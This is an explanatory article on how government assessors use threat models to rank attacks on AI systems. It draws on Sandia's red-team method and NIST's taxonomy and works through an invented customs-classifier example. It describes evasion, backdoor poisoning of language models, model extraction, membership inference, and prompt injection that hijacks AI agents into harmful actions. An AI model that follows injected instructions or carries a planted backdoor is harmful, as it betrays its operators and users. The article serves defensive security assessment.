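# How government assessors use threat models to rank attacks on AI systems

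## Threat models and the attacks they sort

In an AI security assessment, assessors examine what a hostile party could do to an AI system. Government bodies commission or carry out these assessments on systems they build, buy or regulate. The hostile party uses adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make an AI model fail, leak information or serve the attacker by exploiting how it learns or processes inputs. For example, stickers on a road sign can make vision software mistake it for another sign, and a sentence hidden in an email can make a software assistant forward someone's private messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes both of these and many others. It reports that more than 11,354 papers on the subject appeared on a single preprint server between 2021 and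 July 2024.

An assessor, the person or team that examines a system for a government body, doesn't have time to try every possible attack but is expected to report which risks matter. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, has the team work out which attacks are possible and which are most pertinent. Both answers depend on the type of algorithm, the training and evaluation data, access to the component, the goal of the assessment and the threat model.

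### What goes into a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Most also specify whether the adversary acts while developers train the model or after they deploy it. Authors divide the subject differently, though the differences are mostly a matter of organization. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) follows an older scheme with three components (attack surface, capability and goals), while Vassilev and colleagues list the adversary's knowledge separately.

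*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) concerns systems that recognise a radio transmitter from its signal. In its threat model, the adversary acts after training, during recognition, and wants to cause either any wrong identification or a particular one. This timing and goal rule out many attacks. For example, an adversary who acts only during recognition cannot tamper with the training data.

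Knowledge of a model and access to it often go together but are distinct. An attacker may know a model's design from a published paper but have no way to send it an input, or may be able to send it thousands of inputs without knowing the design. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) therefore grades the two separately, with four levels of interaction: none, a single query, a fixed number of queries, and unlimited queries. The single-query level is realistic because malware that has to get past a classifier on a victim's machine may have only one try. Access can also include data. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists a reference dataset that only resembles the training set, alongside the model and the training set itself. Several attacks below need such a dataset.

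### White-box, grey-box and black-box knowledge

A white-box adversary has full knowledge of the model's internals. For example, if a city runs an openly released image classifier without changes, and the classifier's developer has also published the training data, anyone can download and study both.

A grey-box adversary has partial knowledge of the system. They might know which public model an agency started from but have never seen the records the agency used to train it further.

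A black-box adversary knows nothing about the system's internals and sees only its inputs and outputs, like an applicant who fills in an online form and reads "accepted" or "refused".

Sources differ in how they use the labels "grey-box" and "white-box". Vassilev and colleagues classify an adversary who has the model file but not the training data as grey-box, while *SoK: Colluding Adversaries* gives a downloaded public model as its example of white-box knowledge. An assessor does better to list what the adversary has than to rely on the label.

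Researchers also disagree about whether white-box adversaries deserve much attention. Fatima, in *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, considers black-box attacks more relevant because complete access to a company's deployed commercial model is unrealistic. Vassilev and colleagues agree that the white-box assumption is very strong, but defend its use for testing a system against the worst case. They also point out that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give attackers ready white-box access, and that attacks developed on them can carry over to closed models. Fatima's argument holds reasonably well for a model that stays on a vendor's servers, but fails for an agency that runs an open-weight model.

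### Five kinds of attack and the least access each needs

**Evasion** means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. An adversary with white-box knowledge can calculate the alteration. The model's loss, L, measures how wrong its output is for a given input x, and the gradient of L shows how to change each part of x to make the output worse. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where ε keeps the change small enough to escape notice. Stronger methods repeat the step many times. According to *Evasion Attacks* (Farrell, 2023), a Sandia brief for the US Department of Homeland Security, evasion requires only that a model exist and that the attacker have some way to get data into it. The input can also be a physical object, and researchers have misled face recognition with printed eyeglass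 frames.

**Poisoning** means tampering with training data or the training process so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The poisoned model may perform badly overall, or it may have a backdoor and behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. The attacker must at least be able to insert or change some training examples, or alter the model or its training code, but doesn't need to control the labels. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, an attacker can submit files to a malware-sharing platform and let antivirus signatures label them.

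In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. They found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew, so an assessor should not rule out poisoning just because a dataset is huge. Earlier work assumed that the adversary controls some percentage of the data, which would make very large datasets hard to poison, and Fatima suggests that big models with diverse data may be less prone to it.

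**Model extraction** means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it, which requires no other access. The adversary sends many inputs, collects the outputs and, in the most common version, trains a second model on the pairs. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, the adversary cannot make an exact copy, but one that does the same job about as well may be enough. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is under 700 exchanges per account on average, so a cap on each account's queries might not have prevented much of this. Extraction can also be a first step towards other attacks, since an adversary with a good copy can prepare white-box attacks on it.

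**Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to have lower loss on examples they have trained on, so the simplest version checks whether the loss on the record falls below a threshold. Stronger versions train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and compare the target model's behaviour on the record with that of each group. The adversary needs the record and query access to the target model. The stronger versions also need similar data, knowledge of the training set-up and a lot of computing power.

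In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models to test how well membership inference can work. They scored the attack by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Under ordinary training conditions, the attack never reached 0.7. It scored 0.553 against the largest model they attacked, which had about a billion parameters.

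**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its operator's or user's. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces it to how developers build applications. They combine their own instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. Current language models enforce no such boundary. At minimum, an attacker needs to be able to type into the system or, without an account, to place text where the system will read it, such as on a web page or in an email. If the system is an AI agent, which can act through software tools, this hidden text can make it take harmful actions, an attack called agent hijacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports David C's warning that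 this class of weakness may never be fully mitigated, and his advice that defenders work on limiting the damage.

### What the algorithm and the data change

The gradient step above needs a differentiable model, such as a neural network, whose output changes smoothly as the input changes. It fails on a decision tree because the tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so the gradient gives no direction to follow. An adversary can still evade a tree in other ways. One who sees confidence scores can try small changes and use the scores to search for a better input. One who sees only final labels can search along the boundary where the label flips. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques of this sort typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The adversary can also train a substitute neural network on similar data, compute gradients on that, and hope that the altered input also fools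 the target.

Whether an attack is feasible also depends on the kind of input. An image is still valid after a few pixels change, but changing a few bytes of a program may stop it from running. Researchers who applied image-style attacks to network traffic found that many of the altered samples were infeasible because the changes had made them invalid.

To poison a model, an attacker must be able to add to or alter its training data. A remote adversary cannot do this if an agency trains the model once, on records that no outsider supplied or touched. If a system keeps learning from its users, however, an adversary can add data at any time by using it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from conversations as they happened, and hostile users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail in an attempt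 to retrain its spam filter.

Training data also affects how much an attack reveals and how well it works. Learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, but means little if it was a public collection of photographs. Repetition helps the attacker. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice over half the data, instead of once over all of it, the membership score rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

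### The adversary's access and the assessor's

An assessor can have more access to a system than the adversary does. Smith and colleagues want the assessment team to have all the available information about the system, ideally including the training data and the developers' design decisions, but to prioritise attacks by the access that the threat model gives the adversary. The extra information is useful because an adversary may have a year to reconstruct what the developer could give an assessor in an afternoon. An assessor with the model file finds weaknesses faster, and can then check which of them someone with only the public interface could exploit. It would be a mistake to report a success obtained with the file as if any member of the public could repeat it.

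Attackers and defenders can also have different kinds of access. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a survey of defences against backdoors, gives examples of a defender who has the model's weights but cannot see the training data, and of an attacker who can insert samples into part of that data but has no control over the model. A single label such as "grey-box" would not show which kind of access each party lacks.

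### Listing, ruling out and ranking

Listing attacks, ruling some out and ranking the rest are separate tasks. A catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, helps assessors list attacks. They then rule out any attack that needs more than the threat model allows the attacker. To rank the rest, they have to judge which attacks matter more, and a catalogue cannot supply that judgement.

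Suppose a benefits office uses decision trees to flag suspicious claims. The office trained them once on its own verified records, and claimants learn only whether a claim went through. Assessors can rule out prompt injection, because the system contains no language model, and poisoning, as long as the adversary is an outsider. Evasion, extraction and membership inference remain. Evasion probably ranks first, because claimants have money at stake and already control the input. If the office retrained the trees every year on past claims, poisoning would also be possible, because any claimant could add to the training data by submitting a claim.

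*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a software tool, built by the team at the University of Zurich, that separates the steps in a similar way. The user draws the system, and the tool looks up threats for each component in ATLAS and two other catalogues. Not all of these threats are applicable or equally relevant, so the user selects those that belong in the threat model. Quantifying the selected threats is a later, optional stage.

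### Risk, and the trouble with likelihood

Attacks are usually ranked by risk, which combines how likely an attack is with how bad it would be. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), developers' threat modelling addresses impact, while a red team, a group that tests a system by acting as its adversary, helps assess likelihood. A red team can measure an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attack's aim. But likelihood also depends on whether and how often anyone will try the attack, which no test of the system can measure.

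Von der Assen and colleagues consider AI security too new to assess from past records, as one would most hazards, so they ask experts for best-case and worst-case estimates of the number of incidents and the loss from each. The tool then draws 100,000 times from the resulting distributions and shows an optimistic, an expected and a pessimistic loss. The arithmetic is sound enough, but the results can be no more accurate than the experts' guesses.

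Better records would not wholly solve the problem, because a deliberate attacker, unlike a flood, looks for the weakest point in the defences. Attackers also switch methods when a defence goes up and spend more when the prize is larger. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a chapter on securing AI systems, describes criminals who set up a fake hotel, with a lobby, one floor of guest rooms and working room service, to get at guests' computers over the Wi-Fi. One guest was the chief executive of a mining company. Almost a year later, in 2024, the criminals used that executive's email account to instruct the finance chief to wire them millions of dollars. The hotel probably cost hundreds of thousands, and an assessor who had considered the scheme beforehand might well have dismissed it as too much trouble.

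Tests can miss attacks in the same way, on a smaller scale. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find, and that a result describes the model only at the moment of testing. Testing can also change the likelihood of an attack, which it is supposed to help estimate. If the developer closes the easy routes that testers find, some would-be attackers will decide that the rest are not worth the effort.

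## Sandia National Laboratories' method for systems with a machine-learning component

In September 2023, Smith and five colleagues at Sandia, a US Department of Energy laboratory, published a paper in a journal for test engineers that shows how to use a threat model to choose attacks. Few public documents show this as plainly. The US Defense Department sponsored the researchers.

Sandia's method applies to a whole system that includes a machine-learning model. Assessors examine the infrastructure around the model (such as data stores, configuration files and software libraries), measure how well the model performs, and try adversarial attacks on the model. Smith and colleagues assume that a conventional cybersecurity assessment of the whole system takes place alongside this work.

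The steps follow a red-team method that Sandia has used since the mid-1990s. Sandia's *Information Design Assurance Red Team* describes how assessors first profile a system's most likely attackers, covering their knowledge, access, resources, motivation and tolerance for risk. They then use the profiles to judge how much each weakness matters. Sandia's *Collect Data to Address Target Metrics* (2008), a set of course slides for red teams, contains an early form of the rule that Smith and colleagues use. The red team brainstorms attacks and then filters them, and the "key filter is adversary". Specifying an adversary lets the team count only the vulnerabilities that adversary could exploit, instead of every known vulnerability.

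### The eight steps

Smith's (2023) slides for a talk, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, add practical details to several of the steps, including blank tables for the team to fill in.

1. Define the goal and scope. The team establishes what the system is for and how the machine-learning component serves that purpose, and sets the rules of engagement and the threat model or models. In Smith's slides, specialists sketch possible scenarios and the system's owner rates each concern and its consequences.
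2. Staff the team. It needs experts in machine learning and in attacks on it who also understand the system's field of use. Smith and colleagues want the team to be independent of the developers and of the people who run the system, so that nobody risks their career by reporting a problem. Smith's slides are looser, and list a developer and a stakeholder as possible members.
3. Gather information. Before touching the system, the team reads the documentation, interviews developers if it can, and searches public sources for ways to subvert this kind of model. It writes down a first list of possible attacks, each with a specialist's rating.
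4. Discover and scan. The team looks for the points where someone could affect the component, which mostly lie along the route that data takes into and out of it. If the owner has not fully disclosed the component, the team has to find it first.
5. Assess vulnerabilities and performance. The team identifies weaknesses in the model and its infrastructure, and plans how to exploit them.
6. Exploit the weaknesses. The team carries out the attacks and records what happens to the model and to the rest of the system.
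7. Analyse the impact. The team works out what each successful attack would mean for the system's purpose, and matches the results to the concerns that the owner rated in step 1.
8. Write the report, with recommended remedies.

The team fixes the threat model in step 1 and uses it mainly in step 5, to decide which attacks to plan. What it learns in between may call the threat model into question. In step 4, for example, the team may find that the machine-learning model retrains every night from a folder that dozens of contractors can write to, when the threat model mentions only outsiders. Smith and colleagues let the team repeat any step, but they mention this only under impact analysis, after the attacks are over. It would take less work to revise the threat model as soon as the team finds a new route of attack.

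They also don't specify what a threat model must contain. Philip Kegelmeyer, another Sandia researcher, does so in a 2023 talk called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which is also the title of the NIST classification. He says a description of the adversary should cover at least goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. He suggests spending 1% of a project's initial budget on writing it, because a good description exposes unrealistic assumptions. Most early research on evasion made such assumptions: that the attacker knew every internal parameter of the model and could change any pixel of an image.

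### The rule for choosing attacks

Smith and colleagues use five factors to decide which attacks are possible: algorithm, data, access, threat model and goal. The team then ranks these attacks by two of the factors, the access that the threat model gives the adversary and the goals of the assessment.

The team can identify the algorithm and the data by examining the system, but people choose the threat model and the goal in step 1. Different choices can completely change the ranking even if the system stays the same. For example, an owner who leaves insiders out of the threat model removes a whole group of attacks before any specialist has considered them.

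"Access to the component" could mean the assessor's access or the adversary's. If a vendor refuses to hand over the training data, the assessors may be unable to carry out a proper membership inference attack, but a former employee who kept a copy could still do so. For the ranking, Smith and colleagues mean the adversary's access, and it makes sense to read the first half of the rule the same way. If the adversary could carry out an attack that the assessors could not, the report should list it as untested rather than impossible.

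It is also unclear how the access an attack requires should affect its rank. The natural reading is that attacks needing the least access come first, because more people can attempt them. This works well for comparing different adversaries, but less well within a single threat model, where the adversary already has the access. For example, an insider who holds the model file has no reason to start with attacks that need only the public interface.

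Smith and colleagues write of the goals of the "assessment/threat model", as if an assessment and a threat model always had the same goals. They often do, since an agency that wants a reliable fraud detector worries about people who want to fool it. But an agency may ask only about reliability even when the most likely adversary wants the personal records in the training data.

They give no formula for combining access with goals. The team's specialist in adversarial machine learning coordinates the details of the attacks, with advice from experts on the system's field and mission. Smith's slides list four considerations for rating an attack: its ease of implementation, stealth, feasibility, and effect on the model's analysis. They give no scale or weights. Feasibility is a matter of degree here, although the team has supposedly already excluded infeasible attacks. In practice, the distinction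 between excluding an attack and ranking it low is unclear. It is also unclear in the 2008 course slides from Sandia National Laboratories, which describe a vulnerability that the adversary cannot use as "less important" than one they can.

Leaving the weights to the specialist's judgement has some merit, because the method has to cover anything from a fraud detector to a targeting system, and the same weights are unlikely to suit both. But a reader of the report cannot check the ranking unless the specialist writes down the reasons for it.

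### Four classes of attack

Smith and colleagues sort attacks into evasion, subversion, stealing and misuse. They use "evasion" in its usual sense, and one of their examples is a T-shirt with a printed pattern that stops software from detecting the wearer.

Sandia calls poisoning, including backdoors, "subversion." In one experiment it describes, the trigger was a sticker that made the model mistake a stop sign for a different sign.

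Stealing covers model extraction, membership inference and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs). Kegelmeyer illustrates inversion with a face recognition system. The attacker knows a person's name but not their face, and starts with an image that the system scores as equally likely to be any of ten people. The attacker then repeatedly alters the image to raise the score for the chosen name. By the time the score has climbed from 0.10 to 0.85, the image resembles the person's training photograph.

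Misuse means using a model for a malicious purpose, such as making fake videos for political or financial gain. Unlike attackers in the other classes, the attacker may not be trying to make the model fail. Assessors can usually rule this class out for a system that only sorts images into categories, because it offers few opportunities for misuse.

The method has no separate class for prompt injection. An assessor of a system built on a language model could treat it as evasion, since the attacker crafts an input that produces the wrong behaviour, or as misuse, since the attacker uses the system for their own ends. Neither class fits well when an AI agent's actions cause the harm, and the 2023 paper gives no advice on this.

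### What assessors need and what they usually get

Smith and colleagues also rate 14 resources by how much each part of the assessment needs them. "Low" means optional, and "medium" means useful but not necessary. "High" means the team needs the resource but can work around its absence, usually at extra cost. "Critical" means the team cannot complete that part satisfactorily without the resource. Eight of the 14 appear here.

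| Resource | Infrastructure | Performance | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| Machine-learning source code | Medium | Critical | High |
| Deployed component | Critical | High | High |
| Data storage | High | High | High |
| Documentation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
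| Operational environment | Critical | Low | Low |

These ratings concern the assessor's access and don't change with the threat model. The training data is critical for the adversarial part even if the adversary is a stranger who can only submit queries. Smith and colleagues don't explain each rating, but there are good reasons for this one. A team that tries membership inference can't check its guesses without knowing which records were in the training set. It also needs to know where the data came from to judge who could have poisoned it. The deployed component probably matters less because the team can run most attacks on a copy of the trained model.

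The low rating for the operational environment is harder to defend. Lighting, distance and angle affect whether a printed pattern fools a camera, so a team that tests evasion only on digital images may misjudge how well the attack works on site.

The biggest problem is that assessors seldom get the resources they need. Smith and colleagues say that an assessment team typically receives the documentation and the deployed system. They rate these medium and high for the adversarial part, but the team lacks all three resources rated critical. Under the table's definitions, a team in this usual position cannot complete the adversarial part satisfactorily. Kegelmeyer advises agencies to insist on training data and white-box access whenever they acquire a machine-learning system. An agency can best do this before it signs the contract, when the vendor could still lose the sale by refusing.

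When a resource is withheld, the team may use a substitute, such as similar data or a replica of the system. The final report must then state what the team could not assess, which missing resource prevented it, and what risk results from the gap. In Smith's slides, the team starts this record in step 1 and adds to it during exploitation. Without the record, a reader could take "we found no privacy attacks" as evidence that the system is safe from them, when the team might have been unable to try any.

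In their scoring guide for performance, Smith and colleagues count a failure to provide data as high risk, the same category as data with significant biases. A vendor therefore cannot get a better rating by hiding poor data. They offer no such guide for adversarial attacks, so the assessment team reports missing data but has no set penalty to apply.

### An invented example: a customs classifier

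This invented example shows how the rule works. A customs authority photographs every parcel that passes through a mail centre. A neural network labels each photograph "release" or "inspect", depending on whether the packaging resembles that of past seizures. The authority retrains the network every year on two sets of photographs from a courier company. The courier chooses and labels the first set. Customs officers pick the second set from the courier's archive and keep their choice secret, because it would reveal whom they have investigated. To help the courier check its labels, the authority lets it submit photographs and sends back the network's scores.

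The first goal is reliability, meaning that the network should keep flagging suspicious parcels. The threat model names three adversaries.

The outsider is a smuggler who controls only what the camera sees. The smuggler cannot reach the training data, so the team can rule out subversion. The team ranks evasion first. Farrell distinguishes digital evasion, in which the attacker changes the pixels of an image, from physical evasion, in which they change the object itself. The smuggler can use only physical evasion, and has to find a pattern that still works after printing, under the mail centre's lights and at whatever angle the parcel lands. But the smuggler can practise with empty boxes and see which ones arrive opened. Model extraction ranks second because it would take a great many boxes and its only use here is to prepare for evasion.

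The supplier of training data is someone at the courier company, who can photograph suspicious-looking parcels with a small green sticker and label them all "release". The network may learn that the sticker means "release", and any accomplice can then use the sticker. This backdoor ranks first because it works on any parcel and won't show up in tests on photographs without the sticker. Evasion guided by the scores ranks second, since the supplier still has to find a pattern that works when photographed. Wrong labels without a trigger rank third because they help a particular smuggler less, although Kegelmeyer warns that they can lower accuracy without anyone noticing. If the courier company also supplied the evaluation photographs, it could put the same wrong labels on those, and the authority's tests would count the network's mistakes as correct answers.

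The insider is a technician who has copied the model file but cannot change the original. Evasion ranks first again, but it is a much stronger attack here because the technician can calculate a pattern from the network's gradients and test it thousands of times on the copy without posting a box. Passing the file on ranks second because it would let other people do the same.

If the assessment goal changes from reliability to privacy, the authority wants to know whether anyone could discover whom it has investigated. Evasion then no longer belongs on any of the three lists, because getting a parcel past the system reveals nothing about the training data.

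Membership inference is the only attack left for the outsider, and it is barely feasible because the outsider has neither the courier's photographs nor the scores. The team could reasonably record the attack and spend its time elsewhere.

The supplier is now the most worrying of the three. The courier has the whole archive, so it can submit a customer's photograph and check whether the score suggests that the network trained on it. It can also strengthen this attack by poisoning the training data. Kegelmeyer describes adding accurate, correctly labelled examples that are unlike the target. This makes the target look more like an outlier, and outliers are the most vulnerable to privacy attacks. Checking the labels would not catch the poisoning. Model inversion ranks a distant second. It works well on a face recognition system because each label belongs to one person, but here it would at best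 produce an image of a typical "inspect" parcel.

Membership inference also ranks first for the technician, provided the technician can obtain the photographs to test. Inversion ranks second and reveals no more than it did for the supplier.

| Adversary | Ranking for reliability | Ranking for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 1. Physical evasion; 2. Model extraction | 1. Membership inference (barely feasible) |
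| Supplier of training data | 1. Backdoor; 2. Evasion guided by scores; 3. Wrong labels | 1. Membership inference, helped by poisoning; 2. Model inversion |
| Insider with a copy of the model file | 1. Evasion calculated from the file; 2. Passing the file on | 1. Membership inference; 2. Model inversion |

The top attack differs between the two columns in every row, even though each adversary's access stays the same. The adversaries have also changed, although the threat model still describes them in the same terms. For example, a nervous importer might care who else is under investigation, while a smuggler doesn't. A team that changes the assessment goal should therefore also reconsider what each adversary wants.

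The privacy ranking also suggests a simple remedy. The authority could send the courier only the label and not the score, which would make both of the supplier's privacy attacks harder. Kegelmeyer makes this point about a system that distinguishes enemy vehicles from friendly ones, where detailed scores expose sensitive training images. But the scores also show how confident the system is, and its users may badly need that information.

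The rule does not specify how to merge the three lists into one. Smith and colleagues also leave the team to decide whether to rank attacks by how little access they need or by how much damage they do. Physical evasion tops the reliability list if the team ranks by access, because anyone can post a parcel, but the backdoor probably does if it ranks by damage.

### When the adversary can reach the files

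A later paper by two of the six authors, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), argues that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker has cyber access. This qualification affects the insider most, since an attacker who can change files does not need to calculate a subtle alteration to an image.

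If the customs technician can change files on the server as well as copy them, they can edit a configuration file to raise the score at which the network flags a parcel for inspection. This takes a minute and no knowledge of machine learning, so it ranks first for ease on the reliability list. It is not very stealthy, since somebody may notice that few parcels are being flagged. Editing the model itself takes more skill but is harder to spot. Kegelmeyer reports an experiment in which researchers altered the weights of a face recognition model. The model remained 99.35% accurate overall, but identified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time. The privacy list also changes, because the technician doesn't need to infer what is in the training photographs if they can open the folder.

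The qualification makes no difference to the smuggler, who has no cyber access and still has to rely on printed patterns. For the courier, it depends on how the photographs arrive. If they come on a drive that an official plugs in by hand, the courier can only supply bad data, but an account on the authority's server might let it do much more.

Smith and Ingram give examples of attacks at different stages of a system's life. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building models. The standard installer gave priority to the public version, so developers trying to install the genuine component got one that collected their data and sent it to the attacker. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These exploited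 a file format that can run hidden code when someone loads the model. An attacker could also distort a model's results without changing the model, by altering the step that prepares its data.

These cases show that such attacks happen, but not how often compared with mathematical ones. Smith and Ingram take that comparison from Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), who looked at how real attackers work. The idea is not entirely new, because the infrastructure part of Smith and colleagues' 2023 method already covers swapped models and altered configuration files. But they state their ranking rule only in the adversarial part, so a team that follows the paper literally could carefully rank mathematical attacks and leave out the altered threshold. Smith's slides avoid this by putting adversarial, privacy and cyber risks in a single table with one column for ratings.

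Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, make a broader case for such a combined list. Attackers exploit the weakest part of a system whether or not it counts as AI, so a red team that tests only the AI components, or only the rest, isn't imitating a real adversary. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams, none of which reported scanning for vulnerabilities, and 69 on cyber red teams, none of which mentioned exploiting an AI component. They argue that AI systems may differ in kind from other software but have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge the opposing view that AI is so different that cybersecurity habits would hold back its testing. Their claim is debatable for evasion, which has no equivalent of the usual software patch. But they are surely right that the two kinds of attack belong on one list when assessors are deciding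 what to test first.

### Would two teams produce the same ranking?

Smith and colleagues describe their method as an initial process and a starting point. Their paper contains no assessment of a real system, so it offers no evidence that the rule picks out the attacks that matter most. It also doesn't report a trial in which two teams assessed the same system. The final report should be detailed enough for others to reproduce the team's attacks, but another team could reproduce an attack exactly and still disagree about how much it matters. Sandia describes the older red-team method as "designed for repeatability" but gives no measurements.

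Studies of conventional security suggest that individual experts would disagree a good deal. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, Miller, Appleby and colleagues (2013) gave 39 security professionals a detailed description of a typical British government system and ten attacks on it. Working alone, each ranked the attacks by how hard it would be to carry them out undetected. One attack received every rank from first to tenth. The professionals came from seven groups, and agreement within a group ranged from 0.33 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The groups' average rankings, however, were largely in agreement.

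The professionals all had the same list of attacks and only had to judge difficulty, while a team using Sandia's method must also draw up the list and weigh the consequences. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed two small teams of automotive experts who had to find the threats for themselves. Both teams analysed the same system for updating a vehicle's software through a phone app. One team identified the most important assets before looking for threats, and it found twice as many high-priority threats as the other, which listed threats first and ranked them afterwards. With only seven people in all, the difference may be due to the individuals as much as the procedure. It is still a reason for caution about Sandia's method, which also has the team list attacks before ranking them.

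More detailed instructions seem to help assessors agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system for payments by AI agents, one person used a numerical scoring scheme to sort threats into bands of severity. Eight others then applied the same scheme after two practice examples and reached the same band in 111 of 120 ratings. They too were given a list of threats, and people who follow the same instructions can agree on a wrong answer. Even so, Sandia's method gives a team much less guidance.

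The simplest improvement would be to ask more people. The 2008 course slides from Sandia National Laboratories advise red teams to poll several experts and, where resources allow, to carry out the attacks and measure the results. Miller and colleagues found that averaged opinions were far steadier than individual ones, which supports polling several experts. A team could have three or four specialists rank the attacks separately before discussing them, and report where they disagreed. This would take a few hours and show the agency which parts of the ranking depend on who was on the team.

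## NIST's classification of attackers and attacks

Assessors can't easily compare rankings that use different names for the same attack. Sandia, for example, uses "subversion" for what most other researchers call poisoning. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tries to give the field a single set of names in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose current edition dates from March 2025. Researchers at NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute wrote it for people who develop, evaluate and govern AI systems, and its use is voluntary.

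### How the classification works

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

NIST first divides systems into predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, and generative AI, which produces content such as text. A fraud detector is predictive and a chatbot is generative. The two types overlap, because a generative model can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a review is favourable. If the benefits office described earlier replaced its decision trees with a language model, its assessors would need to consider the attacks on both types.

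The training method also affects which attacks are possible. In federated learning, for instance, many participants train one model by sending updates to a central server. A malicious participant can tamper with the model by sending harmful updates, without touching anyone else's data.

For predictive AI, the life cycle has two stages, training and deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and privacy attacks happen after deployment. An attack's stage is when the attacker acts, which may be long before anyone notices the harm.

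NIST classifies attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the model produce the results the attacker wants. A privacy attack, such as model extraction, extracts restricted information about the training data or the model itself. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

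| Goal | Attacks on predictive AI | Attacks on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data and model poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion; targeted, backdoor and model poisoning | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
| Privacy | Model extraction; data reconstruction; membership inference; property inference | Direct and indirect prompt injection; backdoor poisoning; membership inference; extraction of prompts or training data; leaks from user interactions; compromise of connected resources |
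| Misuse | None listed | Prompt injection |

An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model consume as much time or power as possible. Property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as what share of the patients were smokers. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. The index of attacks also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, although that term describes a route into the system more than a goal.

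For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities.

| Capability | What it means | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or changing training examples | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | Altering what the deployed model receives | Evasion; backdoors |
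| Label limit | Having no say over the labels on poisoned examples | Clean-label poisoning |
| Source code control | Changing the learning code or the libraries it uses | Backdoors |
| Query access | Sending inputs and seeing the outputs | Black-box evasion; energy-latency attacks; privacy attacks that need no inside knowledge |

The label limit is the odd one out because it restricts the attacker.

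Attackers of generative AI can also manipulate training data, which may include text from the public internet. They can alter the inputs and other resources that a model uses when it runs, or hide malicious functions in the components that developers use to build the system.

Capabilities mostly cover what the attacker can change or send, and knowledge is a separate category. The technician in the customs example, who copied the model file but couldn't alter the original, has no model control. An assessor who looked only at capabilities might underrate the technician, whose copy makes evasion much easier. Vassilev and colleagues also count knowledge of a system's defences as white-box knowledge. A test against a white-box attacker should therefore assume the attacker knows about any filters and has planned around them.

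### The courier's sticker, category by category

The courier company's green-sticker attack, also from the customs example, can be classified by system, stage and goal. The system is predictive, an image classifier that learns from labelled photographs. The attack spans both stages, since someone at the courier adds photographs with the sticker to the training data and an accomplice puts the sticker on a parcel after deployment. The goal is an integrity violation, because the attack makes the network release parcels that it should flag.

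The attack needs training data control for the photographs and testing data control for the parcel. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the research literature that need both. The courier has grey-box knowledge because it knows many of the training photographs and sees the network's scores, but doesn't know the network's parameters. The index lists this attack as backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023).

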